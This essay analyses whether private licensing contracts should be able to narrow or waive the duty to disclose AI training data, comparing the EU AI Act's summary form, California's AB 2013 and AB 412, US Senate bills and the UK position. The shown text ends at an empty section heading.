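# When private contracts should be able to waive public disclosure of AI training data

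## Training data disclosure, licensing deals and what it means to waive a duty

Training transparency means that the developer of an AI model discloses what data the model learned from and where that data came from. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a "public summary" of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says the summary is meant to increase transparency about data and help people enforce their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. Parts of the United States have introduced their own rules, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

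Meanwhile, publishers, platforms and record labels increasingly sell developers access to their material, often on confidential terms. Those terms can conflict with a developer's duty to disclose its training data to the public. The question is whether a contract between a developer and a rights holder (whoever owns the copyright or a similar right in a work) should be able to remove, narrow or delay that duty.

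### A newspaper archive, scraped or licensed

A developer that wants a newspaper's archive can copy it from the web with a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, or pay for a licence. In 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had trained chatbots on millions of its articles without paying. The suit was still pending at the end of July 2026 (Contreras, 2026). In May 2025 the Times licensed its content to Amazon, partly for training Amazon's own models. The terms were not public, and Amazon would not comment (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Times declined to tell the trade publication Digiday why it had signed with one company while suing another.

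Under the EU's rules, an outsider should learn more about a scraped archive than about a licensed one. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content scraped from them (smaller companies may list fewer). A large newspaper's site could well be among them. For licensed data, developers confirm that they have licences and mark whether these cover text, images, audio or video, but they need not name the licensors. The public knows about Amazon's licence for Times content because the Times announced it.

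In practice, disclosure is less clear than the form suggests. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the entry for crawled domains gives only types of site, such as legal resources and "region-specific portals", without names. Asked whether it held licences from rights holders, OpenAI chose "Other" rather than yes or no, and explained that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives. Amazon has also disclosed little. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, a scorecard from a university research centre, gave it no credit for its licensed sources because it named the Times without making clear whether it had other licensors. Amazon disclosed nothing about payment. The AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gave one model's public summary, last updated in July 2026, a C+, partly because it described the data too generally.

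So a reader may be unable to find out if a particular newspaper's archive was used to train a particular model, whether the developer scraped the archive or licensed it. The rules allow the developer to leave out the name of a licensed archive, but leaving out the name of a scraped one may breach them.

### How developers obtain training data

Training data is the text, images, sound, video and other material from which a model learns. Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model works through billions of examples and predicts a missing piece of each, such as the next word of a sentence. Each round of prediction slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller, more specialised datasets. Specialised material is less likely to be freely available online, and the UK Government suggests that this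 may help its owners sell licences.

Developers get training data in several ways. They download public datasets compiled by others, such as Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and they scrape the web themselves. They license works from rights holders or buy private datasets from intermediaries. They also reuse user data, which is what people type into or upload to their products, and train on synthetic data, the output of other AI models. Some pay people to write examples. OpenAI reported using nearly all of these sources for GPT-6 Astra. Its only equivocal answer was "Other", on licences.

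A developer can get the same news story from Common Crawl, the publisher's open website or a licensed archive, and how much the public learns about it depends on which of these sources the developer reports.

### What a licence usually contains

Most negotiated licences stay private. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from the newsletter Media and the Machine, counts 91 publicly known deals and quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that for each one, 50 to 100 more go unannounced. Lawsuits reveal some terms, but not always in full. In a dispute between Fastcase and Alexi over whether Alexi could train legal-research models on Fastcase's data, the law firm Proskauer had to work from a partly redacted court filing. But some data sellers post their standard forms online, which show how these contracts are structured.

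One of them is DefinedCrowd Corporation's *Data License Agreement* (2022), which covers data for speech, language and vision models. It gives the buyer a non-exclusive right to use the data but not to pass it on. The buyer may sell models trained on the data as long as the data itself does not become available and the models do not reproduce recognisable content from people who contributed data. The seller agrees to cover losses if someone who did not sign the agreement shows that the permitted use infringes their US intellectual property or their data protection rights. When the licence ends, the buyer must delete or return every copy. The seller may inspect the buyer's records to check what it is owed.

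Licences for media content have a similar structure, but with more argument over scope. Lebowitz and Lewis (2024), in *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry*, give the example of a production company that licenses its scripts for a model that predicts box-office revenue but not for one that writes new scripts. Developers usually want a warranty that the licensor holds the rights it is licensing, and they should also seek data quality standards. Licences typically last one to three years. According to the UK Government, some also require the developer to credit sources, report on its use of the material or submit to audits. A rights holder with terms like these may know far more about how a developer uses its work than any public summary would reveal, but it receives that information privately.

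The DefinedCrowd form also has a confidentiality clause, a term that forbids one or both parties to reveal the deal or its contents. The clause lasts for the life of the agreement and three years afterwards. A party may still disclose information in response to an order from a court or regulator, "as otherwise required by law", or where necessary to establish its own rights under the contract. It must promptly notify the other side and allow it to object or seek a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the information. The form never defines "Confidential Information", so lawyers could dispute whether the clause covers the mere fact that a developer bought the data.

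A licence can also limit what the developer knows. The standard terms of ContentX (2026), another seller of datasets, forbid buyers from trying to discover a dataset's "source materials" or composition beyond what they reasonably need to use it. A developer that accepts such a term may not know whose works it trained on, and so may be unable to tell an outsider.

### Mandatory rules, default rules and waivers

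Whether a contract can displace a disclosure duty depends first on whether the duty is a mandatory rule or a default rule. A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties agree. Under minimum-wage law, for example, a worker who signs for less can still claim the full rate. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, as when the law of sales sets a place of delivery for buyers and sellers who never discussed one. To waive a legal duty is to give up its benefit by agreement.

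Legislators sometimes restrict how people can give up their rights. Under UK copyright law, authors have moral rights, including the right to be named on their work. According to the UK Government, an author can waive these rights but cannot transfer them to someone else. A publisher can therefore ask a writer to forgo a byline, but it cannot acquire the writer's right to one.

A waiver can be partial. The parties might agree that the developer will disclose a source's category but not its name, or that it will name the source only after some years. Both count as waivers here if the law would otherwise have required the developer to name the source immediately.

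### Three ways for a contract to defeat disclosure

The simplest kind of waiver is an express one. Suppose a statute entitles publishers to ask a developer which of their works it used, and a publisher promises in its licence never to ask. The promise is binding if the entitlement is a default rule, but a court will disregard it if the entitlement is mandatory. Even a void waiver may deter requests, because a small publisher might not realise that it was still free to ask. A developer would risk little by including one, since the DefinedCrowd form, like most commercial contracts, provides that an invalid term does not invalidate the rest of the agreement.

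A licensing exemption works without any waiver in the contract, because the law itself reduces or removes the duty to disclose data held under licence. On the EU form, for example, a developer can tick a box instead of giving a name. The European Commission's reason is that the rights holders are parties to the agreements, and so presumably know what they licensed. Signing the licence is enough to move the data into the category with the lighter duty, even if the parties never consider disclosure. The ticked box also doesn't show how much of the training data was licensed. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a developer that trained overwhelmingly on licensed works ticks the same box as one with a single licensed dataset.

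The remaining route combines a confidentiality clause with a trade-secret exception. A confidentiality clause alone cannot release a developer from a public duty, but it can help when the statute exempts trade secrets. Information typically qualifies as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value for that reason, and is subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. A confidentiality clause is good evidence of reasonable steps, and it also helps keep the information from becoming generally known. The parties therefore help create the facts on which the exception depends. In the DefinedCrowd form, the buyer also acknowledges that the data "constitutes trade secrets" of the seller. That acknowledgement would not bind a regulator, and it covers the data rather than the fact that someone licensed it. A licensor already named in a press release would struggle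 to claim that its name is a secret.

The "required by law" exception solves only part of the problem, although a clause that contains it cannot block a legal duty. Suppose a statute obliges developers to publish the name of every licensor. The law then requires the developer to name DefinedCrowd. The developer gives notice, DefinedCrowd objects if it has grounds to, and unless a court intervenes, the developer publishes the name without breaking the contract.

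If a statute obliges developers only to state whether they hold licences, no law requires a developer to name DefinedCrowd. The exception for legally required disclosure therefore does not apply, and publishing the name is a breach if it counts as confidential. A statute that requires names but exempts trade secrets has the same result for any name that qualifies as a trade secret.

An exemption combined with a confidentiality clause can leave the public with less information than the exemption alone. The EU form has optional boxes where developers may disclose more than the minimum, and a developer could use them to name its licensors. A developer that has promised secrecy cannot do this without the licensor's consent, so the contract limits it to disclosing what the law requires. The wording of the statute therefore matters more than the wording of the clause.

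### A right to ask and a duty to publish

Whether a contract should be able to waive disclosure may also depend on whom the developer has to inform. A request right only requires the developer to answer a rights holder who asks, whereas the duty to publish a summary requires it to inform everyone. The European Commission adds only a voluntary request mechanism for scraped domains missing from the published list, and there is no equivalent for licensed data.

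A request right has an identifiable holder who can judge what it is worth. A newspaper that has licensed its archive loses little by giving up the right to ask about that archive, because it already knows the developer has it and may have negotiated an audit as well. The newspaper could lose much more under a broad waiver that also covered articles the developer scraped before the deal.

The rights holder who signs a licence is not always the person who made the work. Reddit has announced partnerships that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts, as its terms of service allow. A song may involve a composer, a lyricist, a producer and several performers, each with separate rights. If one rights holder waives disclosure, the others could be unable to find out whether their work was used, unless each has a separate right to request that information.

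No single party holds the benefit of a duty to publish. According to the Commission's notice, the public summary should serve rights holders, but also people whose personal data is in the training set, companies that build products on the model, researchers and consumers. A newspaper can give up its own claim to information, but it is less clear what authority it would have to give up the claim of a researcher who wants to study the model's sources, or of a freelance photographer whose pictures are in the archive. One possible reply is that the legislature created the duty for all these people and can also decide that a licence is reason enough to relax it.

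There are three positions on whether a contract should be able to waive the duty to disclose training data. The first is that the contracting parties should decide, because they are best placed to judge what secrecy is worth and the rights holder has agreed to the use. The second is that no contract should be able to waive the duty, because it protects people who never signed. The third would let the parties keep some items private, such as the price, but require the developer to disclose others, such as the identity of the source.

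## How current laws and bills treat licensed training data

The main disclosure laws in force are the EU AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). Neither has a clause that lets a developer and a rights holder waive the duty to publish, so the duty applies regardless of the licence terms. A licence can still affect how much the developer has to disclose. In the EU, the developer only has to tick a few boxes about licensed data. California's law doesn't distinguish between licensed and scraped data, but it is vague enough that developers may be able to leave out their licensors' names. Bills in California and the US Congress would go further, but none has passed.

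### What developers report on the EU form

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. According to its preamble, the summary should be comprehensive without being technical, and a developer might list the main collections it used, "such as large private or public databases or data archives". The same passage requires the summary to take trade secrets and confidential business information into account.

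The European Commission's mandatory form for disclosing training data has a separate part for each kind of source, and the amount of detail required varies widely. Developers must name and link to every large public dataset, meaning any that exceeds 3 percent of all the public data they used of that type (text, images and so on). For data they scraped themselves, they must name their crawlers, explain the crawlers' purpose and how they handled paywalls and similar barriers, and give the dates of collection. They must also describe the kinds of site they scraped and list the top 10 percent of domains.

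The form divides private datasets from third parties into two groups. The first, in Section 2.2.1, covers datasets that rights holders or their representatives license commercially. These representatives include collecting societies, which license works for many rights holders at once, and content aggregators with the right to do the same. The developer states whether it has any such agreements and ticks the types of content they cover.

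Section 2.2.2 covers all other private datasets, such as one from a data broker that has no licence from the owners of the works. If the dataset is publicly known, the developer lists it by name. Otherwise, the developer gives a general description, which should include the material's language and nature, for example whether it contains personal data or copyrighted works.

Licensed data has the lightest disclosure requirements of any third-party source. A developer must name a well-known private dataset that it bought from a broker, but it does not have to name a publisher that licensed data to it, even if the licence is equally well known. Amazon, for example, could leave out The New York Times despite their public deal.

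In part of the form, the developer describes the languages and types of content in the training data as a whole, and chooses one of three size ranges for each type. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A reader might learn from these answers that a model was trained on Danish press articles, but not whether the developer licensed them.

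The Commission's reason, that the licensors are parties to the agreements, does not apply to anyone who did not sign them. The Commission gives this reason in paragraph 19 of the notice that accompanies the form, where it presents the differing levels of detail as a way to protect developers' trade secrets.

The Commission tried to prevent avoidance in other parts of the form. Developers may not split up a public dataset to bring it below the 3 percent threshold. If they train on the output of an AI model that is not on the market, they may have to describe that model's training data, so they cannot hide a source behind synthetic data. The part on licences has no comparable safeguard. A developer can leave out the name of a licensed archive of any size, even though the preamble suggests that summaries might list large private databases.

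### The same archive by four routes

A newspaper's archive can reach a developer in at least four ways, and what the public learns depends on which one the developer used.

The newspaper is most likely to be named if the developer scraped its website. A large developer has to list the top 10 percent of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. If it trained on pages from 2 million domains, it would list 200,000 of them, including a national newspaper ranked 1,500th but not a village newsletter ranked 900,000th. A small or medium-sized developer only has to list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. With the same 2 million domains, it would list 1,000, so the national newspaper would not be on the list either.

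A developer that gets the same articles from Common Crawl names Common Crawl and provides a link. It does not have to list the newspaper's domain, because the domain list covers only scraping by the developer or on its behalf. If the developer buys the articles from a broker without a licence from the newspaper, the developer describes them in general terms, or names the dataset if it is publicly known. If the developer licenses the articles from the newspaper, it ticks "Yes" and "Text".

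So a newspaper might be missing from a summary for reasons other than a licence. The difference between scraping and licensing is greatest for sites large enough to make the domain list, but these are probably also the sites most likely to be licensed.

Developers cannot always tell which part of the form applies to licensed data. Section 2.2.1 is for datasets that are not publicly available. If a newspaper sends its archive as a set of files, the developer can tick the box. If the newspaper instead lets the developer crawl its public website, the pages look more like scraped data, and the domain should count towards the list. But the Commission's notice refers to "licensed data" without making this distinction, and a developer whose dataset fits more than one part of the form reports it only under the most relevant one. A developer that wanted to keep the newspaper's name private could argue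 that Section 2.2.1 covers the crawled pages, or ask the newspaper to send files instead.

A source may also drop out of a developer's summaries once the developer licenses it. If a developer scrapes a newspaper for one model and licenses its archive for a new one, the first model's summary lists the newspaper's domain, but the new model's summary may not. A reader who compares the two cannot tell whether the developer stopped using the newspaper or started paying for it.

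### Enforcement in the EU

The EU has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 300 million euros for a company with a turnover of 10 billion, and 15 million for one with a turnover of 100 million. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

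Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may omit information that they cannot find, or could find only with disproportionate effort, as long as they explain the gaps. The European Commission also requires summaries for models released under free and open-source licences.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has started to use its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August 2026 the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, and that it has also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

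Enforcement can do little to reveal the source of licensed data, because a developer that truthfully ticks "Yes" and "Text" has done everything section 2.2.1 of the form requires. A developer that falsely denied having licences would be in breach. The AI Office can check whether the developer filled in the form correctly and ask for corrections, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work.

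Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, points out that rights holders have no independent means of inspecting a developer's training data. Unless they have negotiated audit rights, the public summary is therefore their only routine source of information.

The Commission could ask for more detail without a new law. The AI Act leaves the design of the form to the AI Office, and the Commission has said it will review the form in light of experience and changes in technology and the market. A revised form could include the names of large licensors, although the Commission would still have to take account of trade secrets.

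### California's duty to publish

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must post documentation about their training data on their websites before each release or substantial modification, even if the system is free to use.

AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text of section 3111 of California's Civil Code, which lists 12 topics that training data documentation must cover. They include "the sources or owners of the datasets", whether the developer purchased or licensed them, and whether they contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. Other topics include the number and type of data points, personal information, the dates of collection and the use of synthetic data.

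The law exempts three kinds of system: those used only for security and integrity, those used only to operate aircraft, and defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies. It does not exempt licensed data. A developer that licenses a newspaper archive therefore has to address the archive's source or owner as well as the existence of a licence, whereas the EU form covers only the licence.

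In practice the difference may be small, because the law requires only a "high-level summary", which it does not define. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, found no official guidance on how much detail is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic read the requirement as allowing broad categories such as non-public data from third-party partners. The law also refers to "sources or owners", so a developer that obtained an archive through an intermediary might name only the intermediary. It might also state that it licensed some of its datasets without saying which.

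AB 2013 does not make clear whether developers must name their licensors or can describe them by broad category, which makes confidentiality clauses more important. If the law requires names, the usual exception in these clauses for legally required disclosures applies. If a broad category is enough, the exception does not apply, and naming a licensor could breach the contract. Courts have not settled which reading is correct. A developer that has promised secrecy therefore has good reason to choose the broad category, and can tell both the licensor and the state that it has met its obligations.

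It is also unclear whether developers can withhold trade secrets. According to Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024), published before the governor signed the bill, AB 2013 does not explicitly exempt trade secrets, but it does not override California's existing protections for them either. A developer might argue that a licensor's name is a trade secret and cite the confidentiality clause as evidence. The state could reply that the legislature required developers to disclose "sources or owners" and made no exception for secret ones.

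AB 2013 does not set its own penalties. A legislative committee's analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices, as the likely means of enforcement, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty.

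### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has sued California's attorney general to overturn AB 2013. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by forcing the company to speak about how it builds its models. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

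PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported that on 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than most other speech.

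xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that this free-speech organisation filed in support of the law in July. It argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. The judges heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. They are deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Judge Bernal has paused the main case until they rule, and developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime.

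The trade secret arguments could affect licensed data in particular. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. If the courts agreed, the names of confidential licensors would be obvious candidates for protection. California responds that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. That may help the state defend the law, but it also supports developers who say they can comply without naming anyone, so the state could find it harder to insist on names even if it wins.

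### A right to ask, with an exemption for licensed models

Neither AB 2013 nor the EU form requires developers to tell an author whether they used a particular book or photograph. Kochetkov analysed 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents from 2019 to mid-2026, mainly from the EU and the United States. None creates a general duty, owed to authors, to acknowledge the use of their works in AI training.

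California's AB 412, *Generative artificial intelligence* (California Legislature, 2025), would have given some rights holders a way to find out whether their works were used to train AI. As amended on 30 June 2026, the bill would have required developers to provide an online request form. The form would have covered works registered, preregistered or indexed with the US Copyright Office, and sound recordings made before 15 February 1972 that federal law still protects. Rights holders would have had to supply proof of identity and the works' registration numbers, but not a copy suitable for training.

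The developer would have 30 days to search its records and send back a list of the requester's works that it had used. The search would have to find close copies as well as exact ones, including images the developer had cropped and texts it had excerpted. A rights holder could make one request per model each quarter, or more if it had significant new information.

Each day of delay past the 30-day deadline would count as a separate violation, worth $1,000 or the rights holder's actual damages, whichever was greater. A developer that took 60 days to answer a request would commit 30 violations and could owe $30,000. But the rights holder would have to give 30 days' notice before suing, and answering within that time would cure the violation, so a developer could ignore a request until it received the notice and still avoid paying.

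Section 3117.5(f) of the bill would exempt any model that a developer trained "exclusively using covered materials" under licence, as long as the developer had disclosed that it wanted the materials for training generative AI. "Covered materials" are the registered works and old recordings that rights holders could ask about. A licence that a publisher granted for another purpose, such as a search index, would not count.

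The word "exclusively" makes the exemption very narrow. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1 million registered works, of which it licensed 990,000 and scraped 10,000. The model does not qualify, even though 99 percent of the works were licensed, so the developer must answer requests about all 1 million works, including the licensed ones. If it trained a new model on only the licensed works, it might not have to answer any requests about that model.

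The EU's lighter duty, by contrast, applies to each dataset separately. The same developer could tick a box for its 990,000 licensed works and list the main domains from which it scraped the other 10,000. It would benefit from its licences even without licensing everything.

A literal reading would make the Californian exemption narrower still, because a model also trained on out-of-copyright novels or unregistered web pages has not been trained "exclusively" on licensed covered materials. Few developers could meet that standard. A more generous reading would require only that every covered work in the training data was licensed. The bill has a separate exemption for models trained exclusively on the developer's own works, so a film studio that trained a model on both its own films and licensed music would not clearly qualify for either exemption.

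A model that did qualify would be fully exempt. A photographer who suspected that a newspaper had licensed her pictures to the developer without her permission could not use the bill to check. If she was right, the developer might not have had a valid licence for those pictures, in which case the exemption should not have applied. But to make that argument, she would need to know that her pictures had been used to train the model.

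AB 412 does not specify whether a publisher could promise in a licence never to request information about its own works. Under California's Civil Code, people may generally give up the benefit of a law intended solely for them, but may not contract out of a law established for a public reason. A right to ask about one's own works looks closer to a private benefit, so a court might well enforce the promise. The duty in AB 2013 to inform the public would be much harder to waive.

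A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which kept it from a vote of the full state Senate. The 2025–2026 legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### Bills in the US Congress

The *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act), a US Senate bill, has no exemption for licensed data. It would require developers of generative models to send the US Copyright Office a notice with a "sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in their training data, and the office would put every notice in a public online database. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced the bill as S. 3813 on 10 February 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

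The bill covers registered works and older sound recordings listed with the office. Developers would have to file at least 30 days before releasing a model or using it commercially, even if the use was only internal. Developers of existing models would also have to file.

A licensed newspaper archive could therefore appear in the database work by work, if the newspaper had registered it. A confidentiality clause with the usual exception for legal duties would not prevent this, and the bill has no exception for trade secrets. The bill does not require developers to explain how they obtained a work, so the public would learn that the archive was in the training data but might not learn that the developer had a licence. The EU form shows that a developer has licences but not whose works they cover.

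A rights holder could sue a developer that used its work without filing the notice. The court could impose a civil penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, up to a total of $2.5 million a year. The penalty would go to the Copyright Office, so rights holders may benefit more from recovering their legal costs and from a court order barring the developer from using the work until it files. The annual limit does not apply to these remedies, and an order that interrupted the use of a model could cost a large developer far more than the penalty.

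The TRAIN Act, a bill sponsored by Senator Peter Welch, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena, a legal order to produce records, if they believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their works. The information would go only to the owner who asked. Even a newspaper that had licensed articles to a developer could use the subpoena to find out whether the developer had also scraped articles the licence did not cover. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn proposes records of training data use.

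Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### The position in the UK

The UK has no statutory duty to disclose training data. Members of the House of Lords pressed for one while Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the final Act only required the government to report on copyright and AI, which it did in March 2026.

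UK law therefore contains no public disclosure duty for a contract to waive. A newspaper can negotiate for information as part of a licence, and a confidentiality clause can stop it from sharing what it learns. British readers can still consult the summaries that developers publish for the EU and California. UK licensing bodies are also developing a collective licence for AI training, which Kochetkov says would require developers to pay through a collective organisation. Authors could then receive payment without negotiating with a developer themselves, and the scheme's terms would largely determine what they learned about the use of their work.

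### The rules compared

| Rule | Who receives the information | Treatment of licensed data | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Everyone | Developer confirms that it has licences and ticks the types of content; no names required | In force since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Everyone | No exemption; high-level summary covers "sources or owners" and whether the developer bought or licensed data | In force since 1 January 2026; xAI's appeal undecided as of 28 November |
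| California AB 412 | A rights holder who asks | Exempt only if the model trained exclusively on covered works licensed for AI training | Held in committee on 13 August 2026; session over |
| CLEAR Act (US Senate) | Everyone, through a public database | No exemption; summary of each registered work | Introduced on 10 February 2026; not passed |
| TRAIN Act (US Congress) | A copyright owner who obtains a subpoena | Owner can seek records about its own works | Not passed |
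| UK | No one | No duty; the contract decides what the licensor learns | No duty as of the government's March 2026 report |

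## The case for letting the contracting parties decide

In the UK, a newspaper and a developer already decide between themselves what to disclose about their licence, because no statute requires them to disclose more. Supporters of letting the parties decide would allow the same freedom where the law does require disclosure. The duty would be a default rule that the parties could agree to narrow, delay or remove.

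The law lets the parties decide most contract terms. Ben-Shahar, Hoffman and Hwang (2022) describe a "party primacy norm", accepted by most scholars and judges, under which contract law exists to advance the legitimate interests of the people who make the contract. Its few exceptions include mandatory rules against enforcing agreements that harm others. On this view, supporters of mandatory disclosure must show that secrecy harms someone outside the deal, and a general preference for openness is not enough.

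### What the parties know and what they want to keep private

A newspaper that licensed its archive to a developer already knows that the developer has it, so the newspaper would learn nothing new about its own work from a public summary.

Both sides may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Rivals could use a list of licensors to see which data a developer thinks is worth paying for, and then approach the same sources. A publisher that accepted $5 million from one developer would prefer that the next one not know the price, although the effect of publicity on prices is disputed. Even the publisher's name can be sensitive if its writers object to AI training.

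*The Secrecy Interest in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar and Bernstein, 2000) examines what secrecy is worth to a party when the other side breaks the contract. The usual remedy is expectation damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been had the other side kept its promise. Economists had generally favoured this remedy, but Ben-Shahar and Bernstein argue that those economists implicitly assumed the injured party could reveal, at no cost, the information needed to prove its loss. In practice, revealing it can be expensive, especially since US courts give each side broad rights to demand the other's documents before trial.

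Suppose a developer breaks a licence and costs a publisher $2 million. To prove the loss, the publisher would have to reveal what other developers pay it, which would cost it $3 million in later negotiations. The publisher is better off not suing, and a developer that knows this can break the contract at little risk. The two parties could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a fixed sum for any breach, so that the publisher would not have to reveal its other prices.

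Supporters of waiver can argue from this more broadly that secrecy is worth a lot in some deals and almost nothing in others, and that the parties know which better than a legislature does. A uniform duty to publish requires the same disclosure in every deal. But Ben-Shahar and Bernstein write about information that a party must reveal to enforce its own contract. Their argument extends fairly easily to a publisher's prices and sales figures. It is harder to extend to the source of the data, which also matters to people such as the freelance photographer whose pictures are in the archive.

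### Rewarding developers that license

Supporters also argue that a lighter disclosure duty for licensed data encourages developers to pay for it. Suppose a licence for an archive costs $10 million, and a developer expects scraping the archive to cost it $8 million in lawsuits, so it scrapes. If the law then requires developers to name the sources they scrape but not the ones they license, and this developer would pay $3 million to keep the source private, scraping effectively costs it $11 million and it buys the licence instead.

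A developer that valued privacy at only $1 million would still scrape. The exemption therefore affects only developers that were already close to buying a licence. It also works only if developers must disclose scraped data in detail. A developer that can describe its scraped sources in broad categories already has privacy and gains none by buying a licence. Anyone who defends the exemption as a reward should therefore want strict disclosure rules for scraped data.

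The exemption's design also matters. The EU form rewards developers for each dataset they license, whereas AB 412 would have rewarded them only for models trained entirely on licensed works.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 content licensing deals as of April 2026. Media and the Machine counted 91, so the two tallies presumably cover different things. Jurcys and Fenwick say that licences give developers lawful access to reliable, higher-quality data and reduce their legal risk, while publishers get paid and keep some control. None of these benefits depends on a disclosure exemption. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and News Corp later signed a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million. Both deals came before the EU's disclosure duty applied, so an exemption from that duty is unlikely to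 explain them.

Disclosure could lead to more licensing. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the reasoning behind the EU's approach is that creators who know a developer used their works can enforce their rights or demand a deal. This is compatible with an exemption for licensed data, since a developer under pressure over its scraped sources could escape that pressure by buying licences. But the two ideas conflict once a developer has signed, because keeping its licensors' names private makes it harder for other publishers to learn that someone is paying for material like theirs.

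Some critics quoted by Jurcys and Fenwick doubt that transparency rules do much for individual creators, and think the rules mainly help large rights holders enforce their rights. If so, a waiver would take little away from an individual creator, though she would benefit from it only if the licence money reached her.

Jurcys and Fenwick, who are sympathetic to markets, propose that AI agents negotiate licences for creators, which would make small deals cheaper. They aim for a "Coasean bargain", named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected will reach the arrangement that is worth most to them jointly. His argument requires everyone affected to take part in the bargain, but a licence has only two parties. Jurcys and Fenwick would keep their market under legal and institutional supervision, and they do not propose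 that licences should waive disclosure.

### What developers have asked for

Developers and their trade bodies have mostly argued against detailed disclosure itself, rather than for letting contracts waive it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tells Calif. to Nix Copyright Disclosure* (2025), Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, told California legislators on 8 December 2025 that developers should not be required to inform rights holders about the use of their works in training. He said that AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders, and cited OpenAI's contract with The Associated Press.

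A waiver rule would let The Associated Press give up its right to ask about its articles, while an author with no contract would keep hers. Gray's proposal would give neither of them that right. His example also does little for authors without a deal, because The Associated Press already knows that OpenAI has its work.

BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI, wrote to the California Senate's Judiciary Committee on 16 June 2026 to oppose AB 412. It objected to work-by-work disclosure and spoke more favourably of AB 2013, describing its "higher-level disclosures" as an attempt to balance transparency with confidentiality. In the letter, BSA did not discuss licensed data or ask for a right to waive disclosure by contract.

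BSA's argument that developers often cannot comply with AB 412 would carry over to a debate about waiver less well than some of its other objections. BSA argues that no comprehensive, machine-readable register links the billions of items in a dataset to their owners. Developers also process the data heavily before training, and copyright registration numbers almost never survive in it. These are serious objections to a duty to search for one photographer's pictures, but weak ones to a duty to name licensors, because a developer that signed a contract with a newspaper can look up the newspaper's name without searching the dataset.

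BSA's trade secret argument applies better here. California law can protect a compilation of information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and BSA says this may cover how a developer selects and assembles its training data. A list of licensors could be part of such a compilation. But the secret would then belong to the developer, whether or not any licensor had agreed to keep it. A legislature that accepted the argument could protect scraped sources on the same grounds, which would remove the reward for licensing.

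BSA also relies on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. It cites two 2025 rulings, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, in which federal judges accepted that defence for AI training. BSA argues that if a developer can lawfully train on scraped works, California should not penalise it for failing to say which ones it used. This too is an argument against the disclosure duty itself. A developer that can lawfully train without permission also has less reason to buy a licence.

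### Defaults that save trouble and defaults that make someone speak

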